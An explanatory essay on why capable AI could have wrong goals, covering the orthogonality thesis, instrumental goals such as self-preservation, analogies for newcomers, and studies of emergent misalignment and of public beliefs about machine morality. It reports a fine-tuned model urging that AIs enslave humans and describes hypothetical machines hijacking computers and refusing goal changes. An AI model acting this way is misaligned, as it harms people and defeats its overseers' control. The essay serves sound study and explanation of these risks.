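# Explaining to newcomers why a capable AI could have the wrong goals: common intuitions and the analogies used to answer them

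## Background: two ideas that newcomers find hard

The argument for AI risk starts from the claim that a very capable AI system could pursue goals that nobody wanted it to have, and that people might then be unable to stop it. Newcomers tend to resist this argument for two reasons. They expect a highly intelligent system to have good goals, or at least sensible ones. They also expect a computer to do exactly what it is told and nothing else. If either expectation always held, there would seem to be little to worry about, because a system with good goals would not need to be stopped, and one that only obeyed orders would seem no more dangerous than the person giving them.

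David Harket, who had spent some months reading about AI safety for a research project, had trouble explaining the risk to his father. He describes the conversation in the comments under *Too Many Metaphors*, his post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He first explained that AI systems can have goals that differ from human values, that current methods for preventing this are limited, and that a system pushing very hard towards one target can have effects nobody meant. His father concluded that it is risky to give powerful tools to people whose values differ from his, "but that's not existential". Harket realised he had not made his point, which was that the AI systems themselves could pursue the wrong goals even if nobody involved was malicious. He got further by comparing this to a crew that flattens an anthill to make room for a highway. The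 crew has no grudge against the ants, but they don't matter to it.

Everything the father had heard was consistent with machines carrying out somebody's orders, so he reasonably looked for the person giving them. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*, an introductory article on a question-and-answer site, distinguishes between AI systems as tools, which take broad directions from people and cleverly fill in the details, and as agents, which operate on their own and seek out some kinds of future over others. Harket was talking about agents, but his father was thinking of tools.

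Listeners who accept that a machine might have goals of its own tend to run into the other difficulty, which is why something so clever would have bad ones. Harket's account ends before his father asks this, but many people do ask it. *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post asking readers for their best arguments, describes the question as perennial and "often the ultimate curiosity stopper". In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong challenged the intuition behind the question, hoping to make people who hold it argue for it rather than assume it. He was defending a narrower version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

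A lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain why newcomers find these ideas hard. Harket does not mention whether his father programs, and the conversation did not depend on code. Another commenter under *Too Many Metaphors* had studied the subject for more than a year but could not get the point across to friends from a university IT faculty. People who have never programmed do lack the programmer's daily experience of writing one thing and meaning another, and the analogies are largely meant to substitute for it.

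### The terms

**Intelligence**, in this argument, means skill at finding actions that achieve a goal, whether or not the goal is good. A getaway driver and an ambulance driver may be equally good at finding the fastest way across town. In ordinary speech the word also suggests wisdom, a sense of proportion and perhaps some decency, and this difference can cause misunderstandings. cousin_it, a commenter on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, describes several such conversations. He would ask the other person to imagine a machine that looks at every possible action and mechanically picks the one leading to the most paperclips. The other person would reply that such a machine would not be truly intelligent, but would eventually agree that it could still be very dangerous because it was so efficient. That efficiency was all cousin_it had meant by "superintelligent".

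By then the two of them disagreed only about a word, and a second commenter proposed replacing it with "a really powerful optimization process". But someone can agree that such a machine would be dangerous and still doubt that anyone will build one. A sceptic in the same discussion asked what the problem was if nobody was working on a machine that pursues rigid, arbitrary goals with great efficiency.

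A **final goal** is something a person or system pursues for its own sake, and an **instrumental goal** is one it pursues as a means to something else. Someone who drives to the supermarket for chocolate wants the drive only as a way to get the chocolate, which they want for the pleasure of eating it. They would stay at home if they knew the shop had run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, uses this example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" is another word for "final"). He also observes that people who plan well in daily life often become confused when they talk about goals explicitly.

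The distinction matters because one can sometimes predict the means without knowing the end. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives three deliberately unrealistic examples of final goals: calculating as many digits of pi as possible, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping one's own reward button pressed. Factories would help with all three, since they can make computers, diamonds or walls around the button. Staying in operation would help too. A robot fetching coffee doesn't need to fear death to move out of a truck's path. It only needs to understand that it can't fetch the coffee if it is crushed. The page also adds, in a qualification that popular retellings could easily omit, that a robot with no survival instinct might sacrifice itself more readily than a human would if that were the best way to get the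 coffee delivered.

A **conventional program** is software whose steps people wrote out. A **trained model** is software whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted automatically during training. Junk-mail filters come in both kinds. A programmer can write a rule that sends every message containing the words "lottery winner" to the junk folder, including legitimate ones. Or the developers can collect many messages that users have marked as junk or not junk, and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the filter's numbers until it sorts most of them the way the users did. In that case nobody wrote the rule, and nobody can read it by opening the file.

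Most software that newcomers know by name is closer to the hand-written filter. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher quoted in *Against most AI risk analogies*, contrasts newer AI systems with Google Maps, where a person thought about how it should look and then wrote code that determined it. Developers do not produce the newer systems that way. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, describes them as "grown, not crafted", a phrase the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him to explain.

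The **specification problem** is the difficulty of stating a goal, or training a system towards one, so that achieving it gives people what they wanted. For example, a teenager told to get everything off the bedroom floor might pile it all on the bed, which follows the instruction but isn't what the parent wanted. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* gives the more serious example of a system ordered to eradicate cancer, which it could do by eradicating everything alive that might one day develop it. The article points out that the system might know perfectly well that nobody meant this. Like the teenager, it could know what people want without being motivated to do it.

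Explanations of this problem often use the language of conventional programming. The cancer article describes the AI as following "the programming it actually has", and *My proven AI safety explanation (as a computing student)* says of an AI told to make paperclips that "it will do what you programmed it with". This wording is appealing because it turns the newcomer's comforting belief that computers do as they are told into a worry. But it also suggests that somebody typed the goal in, which is wrong for a trained model.

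### What an analogy carries across

An analogy explains an unfamiliar case, the target, by comparing it to a familiar one, the source. It carries over relations from the source, not every detail. For example, people who compare AI to road builders claim that an AI might relate to people as the builders relate to the ants.

The source and target of an analogy must differ somewhere, or the comparison is pointless. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* illustrates this with a lamp that "just sat there, like an inanimate object", which is uninformative because a lamp is an inanimate object. The same essay explains that arguing by analogy can be weaker than arguing directly because an opponent has more places to attack. The opponent can deny that the source has the feature in question, or accept that it does and deny that the target resembles the source in the relevant way.

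The anthill analogy works fairly well for Harket's purpose. Road builders destroy anthills without malice, because the plan for the road doesn't mention ants. A machine whose goal doesn't mention people could harm them in the same way, and this gave the father a way to picture harm without a villain. The analogy is weaker in other ways. Ants did not build the construction company or choose its plans, whereas people build AI systems and have a good deal of say in how they turn out. The story also begins with the road already decided on, and it doesn't explain why an AI would have a goal that leaves people out. A listener who doubts that a clever machine would want such a thing gets a picture of the outcome but no argument for it.

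Communicators do not always check their own comparisons this carefully. *Against most AI risk analogies* complains that people worried about AI are quick to find the flaw when someone likens AI to a toaster or Google Maps, but much slower when a comparison supports their view, such as the claim that humanity will stand to AI as chimpanzees stand to humanity. The paper agrees that Google Maps is a bad analogy and argues only that they should examine the chimpanzee analogy just as closely.

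The source of an analogy can also stop being familiar. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) notes that from the 1700s a "computer" was a person whose job was to perform calculations, and that the machine took its name from the job. By 1950 people were also calling the machine an "electronic brain", explaining the new device by comparing it to a brain. To almost everyone today, the phrase sounds like an attempt to explain the brain by comparing it to a computer. The older comparison to a human calculator may still have some influence, though, since many people expect a computer to behave much like a clerk who works through sums as instructed.

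Harket would like fewer metaphors. Members of his project group, who had read less than he had, often used comparisons with human beings and talk of nanobots as grounds for dismissing the whole position. One of these comparisons was probably that of AI with the European settlers of America, which Harket had heard at length in a four-hour debate between Yudkowsky and the scientist Stephen Wolfram. A reader disagreed, saying that ideas such as optimisation and orthogonality had been completely new and hard to understand, and that the metaphors and parables had made them intelligible. Harket granted that his own evidence was anecdotal and that the reader had given him a counterexample. His working rule, that analogies "work best when they support a precise concept, not when they replace it", fits both experiences, though he bases it on only a handful of conversations.

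### Who explains, and where newcomers ask

Philosophers supplied much of the argument, though not always for the public. Armstrong wrote his paper mainly for other philosophers. Popularisers then reworked the material. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, for example, loosely adapts Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* into questions and answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published its own introduction to AI as an extinction threat, *The problem* (2025). Campaign groups such as PauseAI make the case to voters and politicians. Forum writers share scripts for talking to friends and family. *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* offers a conversation template for less technical people (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). Its author recommends the template based on "personal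 success" and asks others what has worked for them.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started what is probably the most systematic of these efforts. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* describes it as a project to build an interactive list of frequently asked questions about existential risk from AI. According to its article *What is instrumental convergence?*, the site, AISafety.info, has since grown to more than 300 articles. Its chatbot searches a curated collection of writing on AI safety, uses a language model to summarise the relevant passages, and links to them so that readers can check for errors.

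Newcomers' own questions are harder to find, partly because people are embarrassed to ask them. In June 2022, two days after Yudkowsky posted a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Aryeh Englander opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* on LessWrong. He had questions about the list but had been reluctant to ask them, because he did not want to be yelled at or look uninformed, and he had no time for the homework he felt people would expect him to do first. In his thread he required no homework, forbade insults, and encouraged people to post questions they had heard from others, so that anyone could pass off their own question as someone else's. The thread drew 526 comments. LessWrong's *AI Questions Open Threads* index lists seven successors over the following thirteen months, with 41 to 132 comments each.

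Some questions people asked are close to the father's trouble. In *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, one participant understood why a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would be very bad, and some of the reasons it is difficult to give a system the right ones, but found it hard to imagine an AI that "actually has 'goals'" at all.

But the participants in these threads are a skewed sample. Early in Englander's thread, someone asked why everyone assumes that an AGI would be a "utility maximizer", a system that always acts to get the highest possible score on some fixed measure of how good an outcome is. Another early participant has a doctorate and trains language models for a living. People who have never programmed and have never heard of LessWrong do not post there, so their objections are mostly recorded by whoever was trying to persuade them. Harket's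 account is generous to his father, but cousin_it, in recounting his paperclip conversations, calls the other speaker "Victim".

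## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The standard wording of the thesis comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, like those of a graph, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. Bostrom restates the thesis more plainly, saying that "more or less" any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal.

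Bostrom writes "more or less" in that sentence because some combinations of intelligence and goal fail. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. He writes "in principle" because he is claiming only that the other combinations are logically possible. In a footnote he warns that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system some particular goal, including one that respects human beings.

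Bostrom also separates being intelligent from being reasonable. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting events and making plans, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence. For the same reason, he thinks the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would act on.

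Armstrong, who defended a narrower version of the thesis in 2013, concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took twenty years to look up each time. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He doesn't try to show that an agent could move freely from one combination of intelligence and goal to another.

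Armstrong mainly argues by asking what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe. If no efficient system could pursue a particular goal that survives the exclusions, then even a society that spent a million years trying to design one, with huge resources and every reason to succeed, would have to fail. Armstrong considers this an extraordinary claim. In case the goal is repugnant, he gives the society a motive to try anyway. A powerful and truthful being will destroy everyone unless they produce the design, and it guarantees that nobody will ever run it.

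For systems that people might really build, he points to the range of human goals. Religious saints, serial killers and firefighters have all had human intelligence, so an AI modelled on a human mind could presumably have the goals of any of them. He is more cautious here, writing that his arguments make the thesis more likely for systems within our reach but do not prove it. The thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

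### One planner, two scoring rules

Another of Armstrong's arguments is easier to explain to a newcomer. It involves an "Oracle", a superintelligent machine that only answers questions, and does so accurately. An ordinary AI with any goal could use the Oracle to predict the result of each of its options, then choose the one that best serves that goal. Together, the two would behave like a superintelligent system with that goal, so anyone who says such a system is impossible must also say that nobody could ever build the Oracle.

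A small invented example shows how this works. A planner has some money to spend and has forecast the results of three plans.

| Plan | Stamps collected | Patients cured |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buy a dealer's stock | 9,000 | 0 |
| Pay for a clinic | 0 | 400 |
| Hold a charity stamp fair | 3,000 | 150 |

The planner scores each plan and picks the highest-scoring one. If the score is the number of stamps, the planner buys the dealer's stock. If the score is the number of patients, it pays for the clinic. If the score is the number of patients but only plans yielding at least 1,000 stamps qualify, it picks the fair. The forecasts are the same in all three cases, and only the scoring rule changes.

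Call the forecast for a plan *f*(*p*) and the scoring rule *U*. The planner picks the plan *p* for which *U*(*f*(*p*)) is largest. Its intelligence depends on how accurate *f* is and how many plans it can generate, while *U* defines its goal. Suppose an improved planner detects that most of the dealer's stamps are forgeries and only 2,000 are real. Under the stamp rule, it switches to the fair. It has become better at collecting stamps, and 150 patients benefit, but they don't affect the score. If a later improvement turned up a plan with 3,001 stamps and no patients, the planner would switch again.

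Rob Miles popularised an extreme version, the "deadly stamp collector", in a June 2015 video for the YouTube channel Computerphile (TheTVDB, *Deadly Truth of General AI?*, 2020). Nick Hay describes such a device on the website Lifeboat. It has an internet connection for a year and a model of the world that predicts the effects of whatever it sends. For every possible sequence of messages, it forecasts how the year will end and counts the stamps. Then it sends the sequence with the highest count.

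Some of those sequences would take over other people's computers. Readers may ask whether the device would realise that its owner had not meant this, or whether it would stop at 170,000 stamps. It would do neither, because no step compares the result with what the owner intended, and the device always picks the sequence that yields the most stamps, even if the难difference is a single stamp. No real computer could search every possible sequence of messages, so the device illustrates what follows from a scoring rule but doesn't show how engineers would build a real system.

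A newcomer may also wonder whether the planner would reconsider its rule. Suppose the original table had a fourth plan, in which the stamp planner rewrites its rule to count patients and follows that instead. It must score this plan with its current rule. A planner that counted patients would pay for the clinic and collect no stamps, so the fourth plan scores zero, below the plan to get the dealer's stock. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes the same argument about a machine that makes paperclips, except when giving up its goal would be the best way to get paperclips. This could happen if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it came across unless the first machine changed its goal, and offered it a huge number of paperclips if it did.

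This shows that skill and goal can be separated in a planner built this way, with its forecasts in one part and its scoring rule in another. Armstrong says the thesis is "trivially true" for such a design, since the designers could put in a different rule. But he notes that many designs, including neural networks and human beings, do not work like that. The developers of a neural network, the kind of trained model behind today's chatbots, can't find the word "stamps" in it and replace it with "patients".

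The planner filled in both columns of the table before anyone had said which one counted, but a planner with limited time would skip the column that didn't affect its score. After years of forecasting only stamps, it would be a poor judge of clinics if somebody changed its rule. *Orthogonality is expensive* makes a related argument that full generality takes prohibitive resources, so a complete separation of goals from intelligence is one extreme among many possible designs and shouldn't be taken as the default. A capable planner could still have either goal, because someone could train another one on patients from the start. But these arguments do count against imagining real systems as all-purpose intellects with a slot for the goal.

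### Possible, likely, or a product of training

People who explain the thesis often slide from saying that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal to saying that it probably will. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- **The possibility claim:** a highly intelligent system with a harmful or pointless goal could exist.
- **The likelihood claim:** there is a substantial chance that people will actually build one.
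- **The training claim:** the methods developers use at present would produce one.

Bostrom and Armstrong argue for the possibility claim. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states explicitly that the thesis is about the space of possible designs, not about what any researcher would want to build. His strong form is a bolder claim than bare possibility. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. On the strong form, a machine with paperclips as its final goal could be at least as good at this, and its mind would not need to be twisted or defective in any way. This is still a claim about possible designs and doesn't cover how often anyone will build them.

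The name of the thesis encourages the confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Even if intelligence and goals were uncorrelated, and only a tiny fraction of possible goals were compatible with human life, it wouldn't follow that a superintelligent system would almost certainly be a disaster, because developers don't draw goals at random. A manufacturer could paint a car any of several million colours, but most cars are white, black or grey because people choose the paint. AI developers choose too, and nearly all of them would like a system that people can live with. They may fail to build one, but we can't tell how often from the number of possible goals.

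Both founding papers contain sentences that are easy to misread. Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, by which he seems to mean that few pairings of intelligence and goal are impossible. A hurried reader could think he means that all pairings are about equally common, though he expects designers to aim at a narrow range of goals. Bostrom says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He may be right, but the thesis does not support this claim about difficulty. If the claim is true, some pairings are much easier to reach than others, and intelligence and goals do not vary independently in practice.

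A commenter under *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The commenter considers it obviously true in principle, since one could build a machine to demonstrate it, but obviously false in practice, since some pairs of intelligence and goal are much easier to build than others. The post itself objects to settling the question by picturing a brilliant paperclip-maker. We can just as easily picture a brilliant reasoner who is right about everything except that it denies evolution, and we don't expect AI developers to end up with one of those. This is a fair objection to the claim that such an AI is likely, but it doesn't weaken the claim that one is possible, because a case that someone can coherently describe is at least some evidence of what could exist.

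Even if intelligence and goals are closely related, the outcome could still be bad for people. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, disputes the strong form of the thesis on the ground that some goals help the systems that have them survive. It argues that among systems that compete and improve themselves, goals that favour intelligence and keep options open should tend to win. If that process has an end point, the author expects it to be the pursuit of intelligence itself, with no guarantee that humans would have a place in it.

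Which of the three claims does the argument for risk need? Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard version from two premises: AI may reach a superintelligent level at which humans lose control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They object that these premises can't be combined, because the first is about general intelligence and the second is only about skill in pursuing a goal. Häggström replies that skill in pursuing a goal is enough for both. That seems right for the stamp collector. If it could outplan everyone who tried to stop it, its owner would lose control of it, whatever else it could or couldn't think about.

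Even if Häggström is right, the second premise shows only that a capable AI could have the wrong goals. It rules out the comforting idea that a clever enough machine would turn out good whatever its builders did. Yudkowsky draws two similarly modest conclusions from the thesis, that people can build a nice AI and that if they get it wrong, the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. To show that the danger deserves attention, an explainer also needs the likelihood claim, but only in the sense that the chance is too large to ignore. Supporting that claim takes evidence about what people are building and how, and much of it has to come from the way developers train AI systems. The explainer doesn't need to show that the danger is nearly certain or that goals and intelligence are unrelated.

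### What narrow training did to a model's apparent values

Training rewards what a system does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the planner's designers could not write its scoring rule and had to reward its good choices instead, and that in every training example the plan with the most stamps happened to cure the most patients. A planner that counted stamps would make the same choices and earn the same rewards as one that counted patients. The designers would find out which they had only when the plan with the most stamps was not the one that cured the most patients.

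Researchers still disagree about what motivations training produces in such cases. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes several rival views. In one, reward shapes a collection of context-dependent habits; in another, a powerful AI might end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The views share the justification that an AI with any of these motivations would behave in ways that training rewards. Good behaviour during training therefore can't settle the training claim.

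In a well-known experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training can affect a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training. They started with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, and fine-tuned it, which means they gave the finished model a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user was not told about. None of the examples mentioned morality, politics or the future of AI.

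The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The misaligned answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans and harmful advice in response to innocent requests. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because a narrow bad habit had led to a broad change in the model's behaviour.

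Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The second result is more revealing because the flawed code was the same and only the request had changed. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, as well as the code itself.

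Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) gives a second-hand summary of later work on why this happens. Separate fine-tuning runs arrived at the same internal representation of general misalignment. This general solution fitted the training examples better than a narrow one and was harder to disturb. If the summary is accurate, training made the model bad in general more easily than it could make it bad in one narrow way. AI safety experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict the broad effect, which is a reason to be wary of confident predictions about what training will do.

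The experiments modestly support the possibility claim. The same model could sound decent before a short round of training and vicious after it, so its ability to answer questions was evidently not what had kept its apparent values in place. But GPT-4o is far from superintelligent, and recommending the enslavement of humanity in answer to a question does not show that a model pursues it as a final goal. Four out of five answers to those same questions were not misaligned, which is unlike how an AI that cared only about collecting stamps would behave.

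The experiments bear most directly on the training claim. Betley and colleagues trained a model to do one thing, and it also changed in ways that the training examples didn't cover. This undermines the assumption that developers get only the values they train for. The experiments don't show that ordinary training produces dangerous goals, because the researchers chose bad examples on purpose, and a developer who noticed thousands of sabotaged answers in a training set would normally remove them.

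On the likelihood claim, the experiments give no estimate of how often a harmful system will appear, and they fit badly with the idea that goals vary freely. The model's bad traits appeared together, as if they were connected, and good traits may be connected too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behaviour.

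## Why people expect an intelligent machine to be good

People tend to expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Myers and Everett (2026) tested this in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, using nine preregistered experiments with nearly 3,900 participants. In one experiment, British adults read that experts had rated the intelligence of either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low. They thought the highly intelligent version of each was more moral. In another, participants read that a medical breakthrough had made Tom far more intelligent, or that a machine learning breakthrough had done the same for OmegaAI. Ratings of OmegaAI's morality rose more than ratings of Tom's.

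The participants might have meant only that a clever agent understands morality better. So the researchers also asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing the norms and predicting which actions would turn out badly, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harming them. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to its meaning in the orthogonality thesis. Participants rated more intelligent agents higher on both competence and motivation, though competence rose more. Relative to how much the ratings varied, the rise in motivation was about twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom. A companion experiment that compared separate groups of participants also found higher motivation ratings for the more intelligent agents, but it did not find a larger rise for OmegaAI than for Tom.

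Some of this may be reasonable. One of the motivation questions asked how much the agent cared about being unbiased and impartial, which a participant could see as part of a machine doing its job well. Participants may also have been generalising from real products. Myers and Everett note that the more capable AI systems now in use tend to agree better with human moral judgements. They attribute this largely to the effort developers put into safety training, and warn that people who credit the intelligence instead will misjudge a system if its developer makes less effort.

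People who expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral don't necessarily expect it to be more moral than a person. Participants in one pilot study for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* did not expect this even of a highly intelligent AI, according to the paper's supplement. An older study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), found something similar. It showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on whether some act was wrong. In each pair, a student had written one passage and GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, had written the other. Before they knew this, participants rated GPT-4's passages as fairer, more trustworthy and more virtuous. But after learning that a computer had written half the passages, they rated the likelihood of a computer ever surpassing a human in moral intelligence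 at 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint.

In one of Myers and Everett's pilot studies, people who read an optimistic account of how intelligent future AI would become expected it to be more moral and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous. A newcomer may therefore already accept that a powerful machine is dangerous while assuming that its intelligence will make it somewhat decent. At least five lines of thought lead to that assumption, or to the related one that a machine couldn't have goals at all, and each has had serious defenders.

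### "Intelligent" seems to include "wise"

One argument holds that an intelligent being is wise, and a wise being does not devote itself to something cruel or pointless, so a superintelligent machine would not either. In everyday speech this is nearly true by definition, since we would hesitate to call someone intelligent who had ruined their life, and their family's, over a stamp collection. Socrates went further and argued that virtue is a form of knowledge, so nobody does wrong knowingly. Kant grounded moral agency in rationality. In a modern version, Müller and Cannon reason that if a superintelligence outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, it must also outperform them at ethics, because ethics is one of those domains.

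The usual reply is to set aside the word "intelligent" and ask only how good the machine would be at getting results, as cousin_it's paperclip conversations do. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument for existential risk, but they accept that a machine that is only good at getting results could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

This reply is correct, but it may not persuade many people. Myers and Everett gave their participants the narrow definition of intelligence, and the participants still inferred good motives from it. A listener may likewise accept an explainer's careful definition and still expect an intelligent machine to be good, because that expectation rests on something other than the word "intelligence".

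### Knowledge and decency seem to go together

One basis for this expectation may be experience of other people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that anyone who really accepts the practical version of the orthogonality thesis "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes this approvingly, along with his example of the professors who became Nazis. Aaronson describes these professors as mostly mediocrities who resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck, and counts Werner Heisenberg among a few exceptions. The economist Scott Sumner has also suggested that agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a post replying to Sumner, grants that one could trace a similar trend through the animal kingdom, but does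 not treat this as much reassurance.

The argument assumes that people who understand more tend to behave better, that their understanding is what improves them, and that it would improve a machine too. The evidence for the first assumption is weaker than the example suggests. Many of the great scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts under Nazi laws, so their departure is little evidence that understanding physics had made them better people. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* reports research in which people who scored higher on cognitive tests endorsed a set of basic moral values less strongly. But the study measured what people said they valued, and people who endorse those values less strongly may still treat others well.

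Even if the pattern is real, it may not be because knowledge creates good motives. A commenter under *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that most people already want the people around them not to suffer, and knowledge helps them act on that. A child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop stealing, but a psychopath who learned the same thing would not. On this account, Aaronson can still believe in education, because most of the people it works on already have some decent motives.

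People have those motives partly because they belong to a social species. Bostrom allows that any intelligent social species might develop loyalty to its group, resentment of free-riders and a concern for reputation, but adds that an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, which is otherwise critical of how people use the thesis, considers this a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks AI is bound to behave morally. Chatbots complicate this answer a little, since developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing and they may pick up human attitudes from it. But their decency would then come from the writing and the training, and a developer could not count on intelligence alone to produce it.

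Explainers often answer this intuition with the example of clever criminals. A fraudster who takes thousands of people's savings may be brilliant at planning and at reading his victims, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. But it could still make decency more likely, and a listener can fairly reply that most clever people are not fraudsters. The example can also mislead newcomers like Harket's father, who were already looking for a villain. The fraudster wants money and status, as many people do, and he knows he is doing wrong. The machine in the argument for AI risk might have a goal that no human has ever had, and no ill will toward anyone.

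The 2026 paper *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* defends the intuition on biological grounds. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden". It concludes that stories about paperclip machines are highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values completely. The biology is plausible, but the values are the organism's own. A fox's intelligence serves the fox's needs, and it helps the fox kill hens. If the same holds for trained models, their intelligence will come with values, and how people fare will depend on what those values are.

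### A clever enough mind would discover what is right

Philosophers have been most interested in a different argument. If some things really are right and others wrong, a mind far better than ours at finding the truth should also learn which are which, and then act on it.

Häggström shows that this requires three claims to all be true. There must be objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone wants (moral realism). A sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (he calls this moral cognitivism). And once an agent has learned them, that knowledge must compel it to act on them (moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and points out that philosophers dispute every part.

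He illustrates why motivation matters with a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments many times, but he suggests its likely reaction would be "Yes, but so what". Even if the Commandments were the objective moral truth and the machine discovered this, unless the discovery itself motivated the machine, it would only have learned another fact about the world, which might help it predict what people will object to.

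Some respected philosophers believe that discovering moral truths would motivate an intelligent machine to act on them. Myers and Everett cite Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau for the view that moral reasons intrinsically motivate any rational agent. They also cite Alan Gewirth's principle that an agent must respect the basic rights of others or contradict itself. At least one writer on AI has used this principle to argue that machines would converge on certain moral systems.

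*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends all three claims. To support the claim about motivation, it uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The essay argues that he would start caring if he became fully rational, because the day of the week makes no difference to how much pain hurts, and that a fully rational machine would similarly see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. It also argues that a machine could learn moral truths, because one able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and if it can grasp mathematical facts, which nobody can see or touch, it can grasp moral ones too.

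One commenter accepts the comparison with mathematics but draws a different conclusion from it. For many centuries Euclid's assumption about parallel lines seemed too obvious to doubt. Then mathematicians dropped it and found other geometries that were just as consistent. The commenter suggests that the assumption that happiness is good may be similar, and that an intelligent being that didn't start from it could reason its way to a coherent morality that most people would find horrible. So even if moral realism is true, being good at reasoning might not be enough to reach the right answer, because reasoning has to start from some assumption.

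Psychopaths are a harder case for the claim about motivation than the fraudster was for the claim about decency in general. Myers and Everett cite research suggesting that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms well while feeling little pull to follow them. The essay replies that caring about strangers on rational grounds requires following a complex argument of Parfit's and having the strength of will to act on it, which most humans lack but a fully rational machine would have. This is a fair logical point, since no psychopath is perfectly rational. But neither is any other human, so human examples can't settle the matter, and the argument has to rest on a disputed theory of what perfect rationality requires. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, also considers the combination of realism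 and internalism and rejects it as an objection to the thesis.

The argument depends on all three claims being true. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument about 51 per cent. The essay's author puts moral realism at 85 per cent and the orthogonality thesis at close to 50 per cent. The author also tries to raise the figure for realism to 92.5 per cent with a wager, arguing that if realism is false then nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. This is a mistake, because a wager can give someone a reason to act as if a claim were true, but it can't make the claim more probable or a machine more likely to be moral. A commenter also objects that people who deny moral realism can still want very much for humanity to survive.

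The essay's author remains "very worried" about AI and puts the chance that it ends humanity at about 8 per cent. Häggström, who is sceptical of the Tall Order, puts the risk over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent. They disagree about much of the philosophy, but neither considers the risk negligible.

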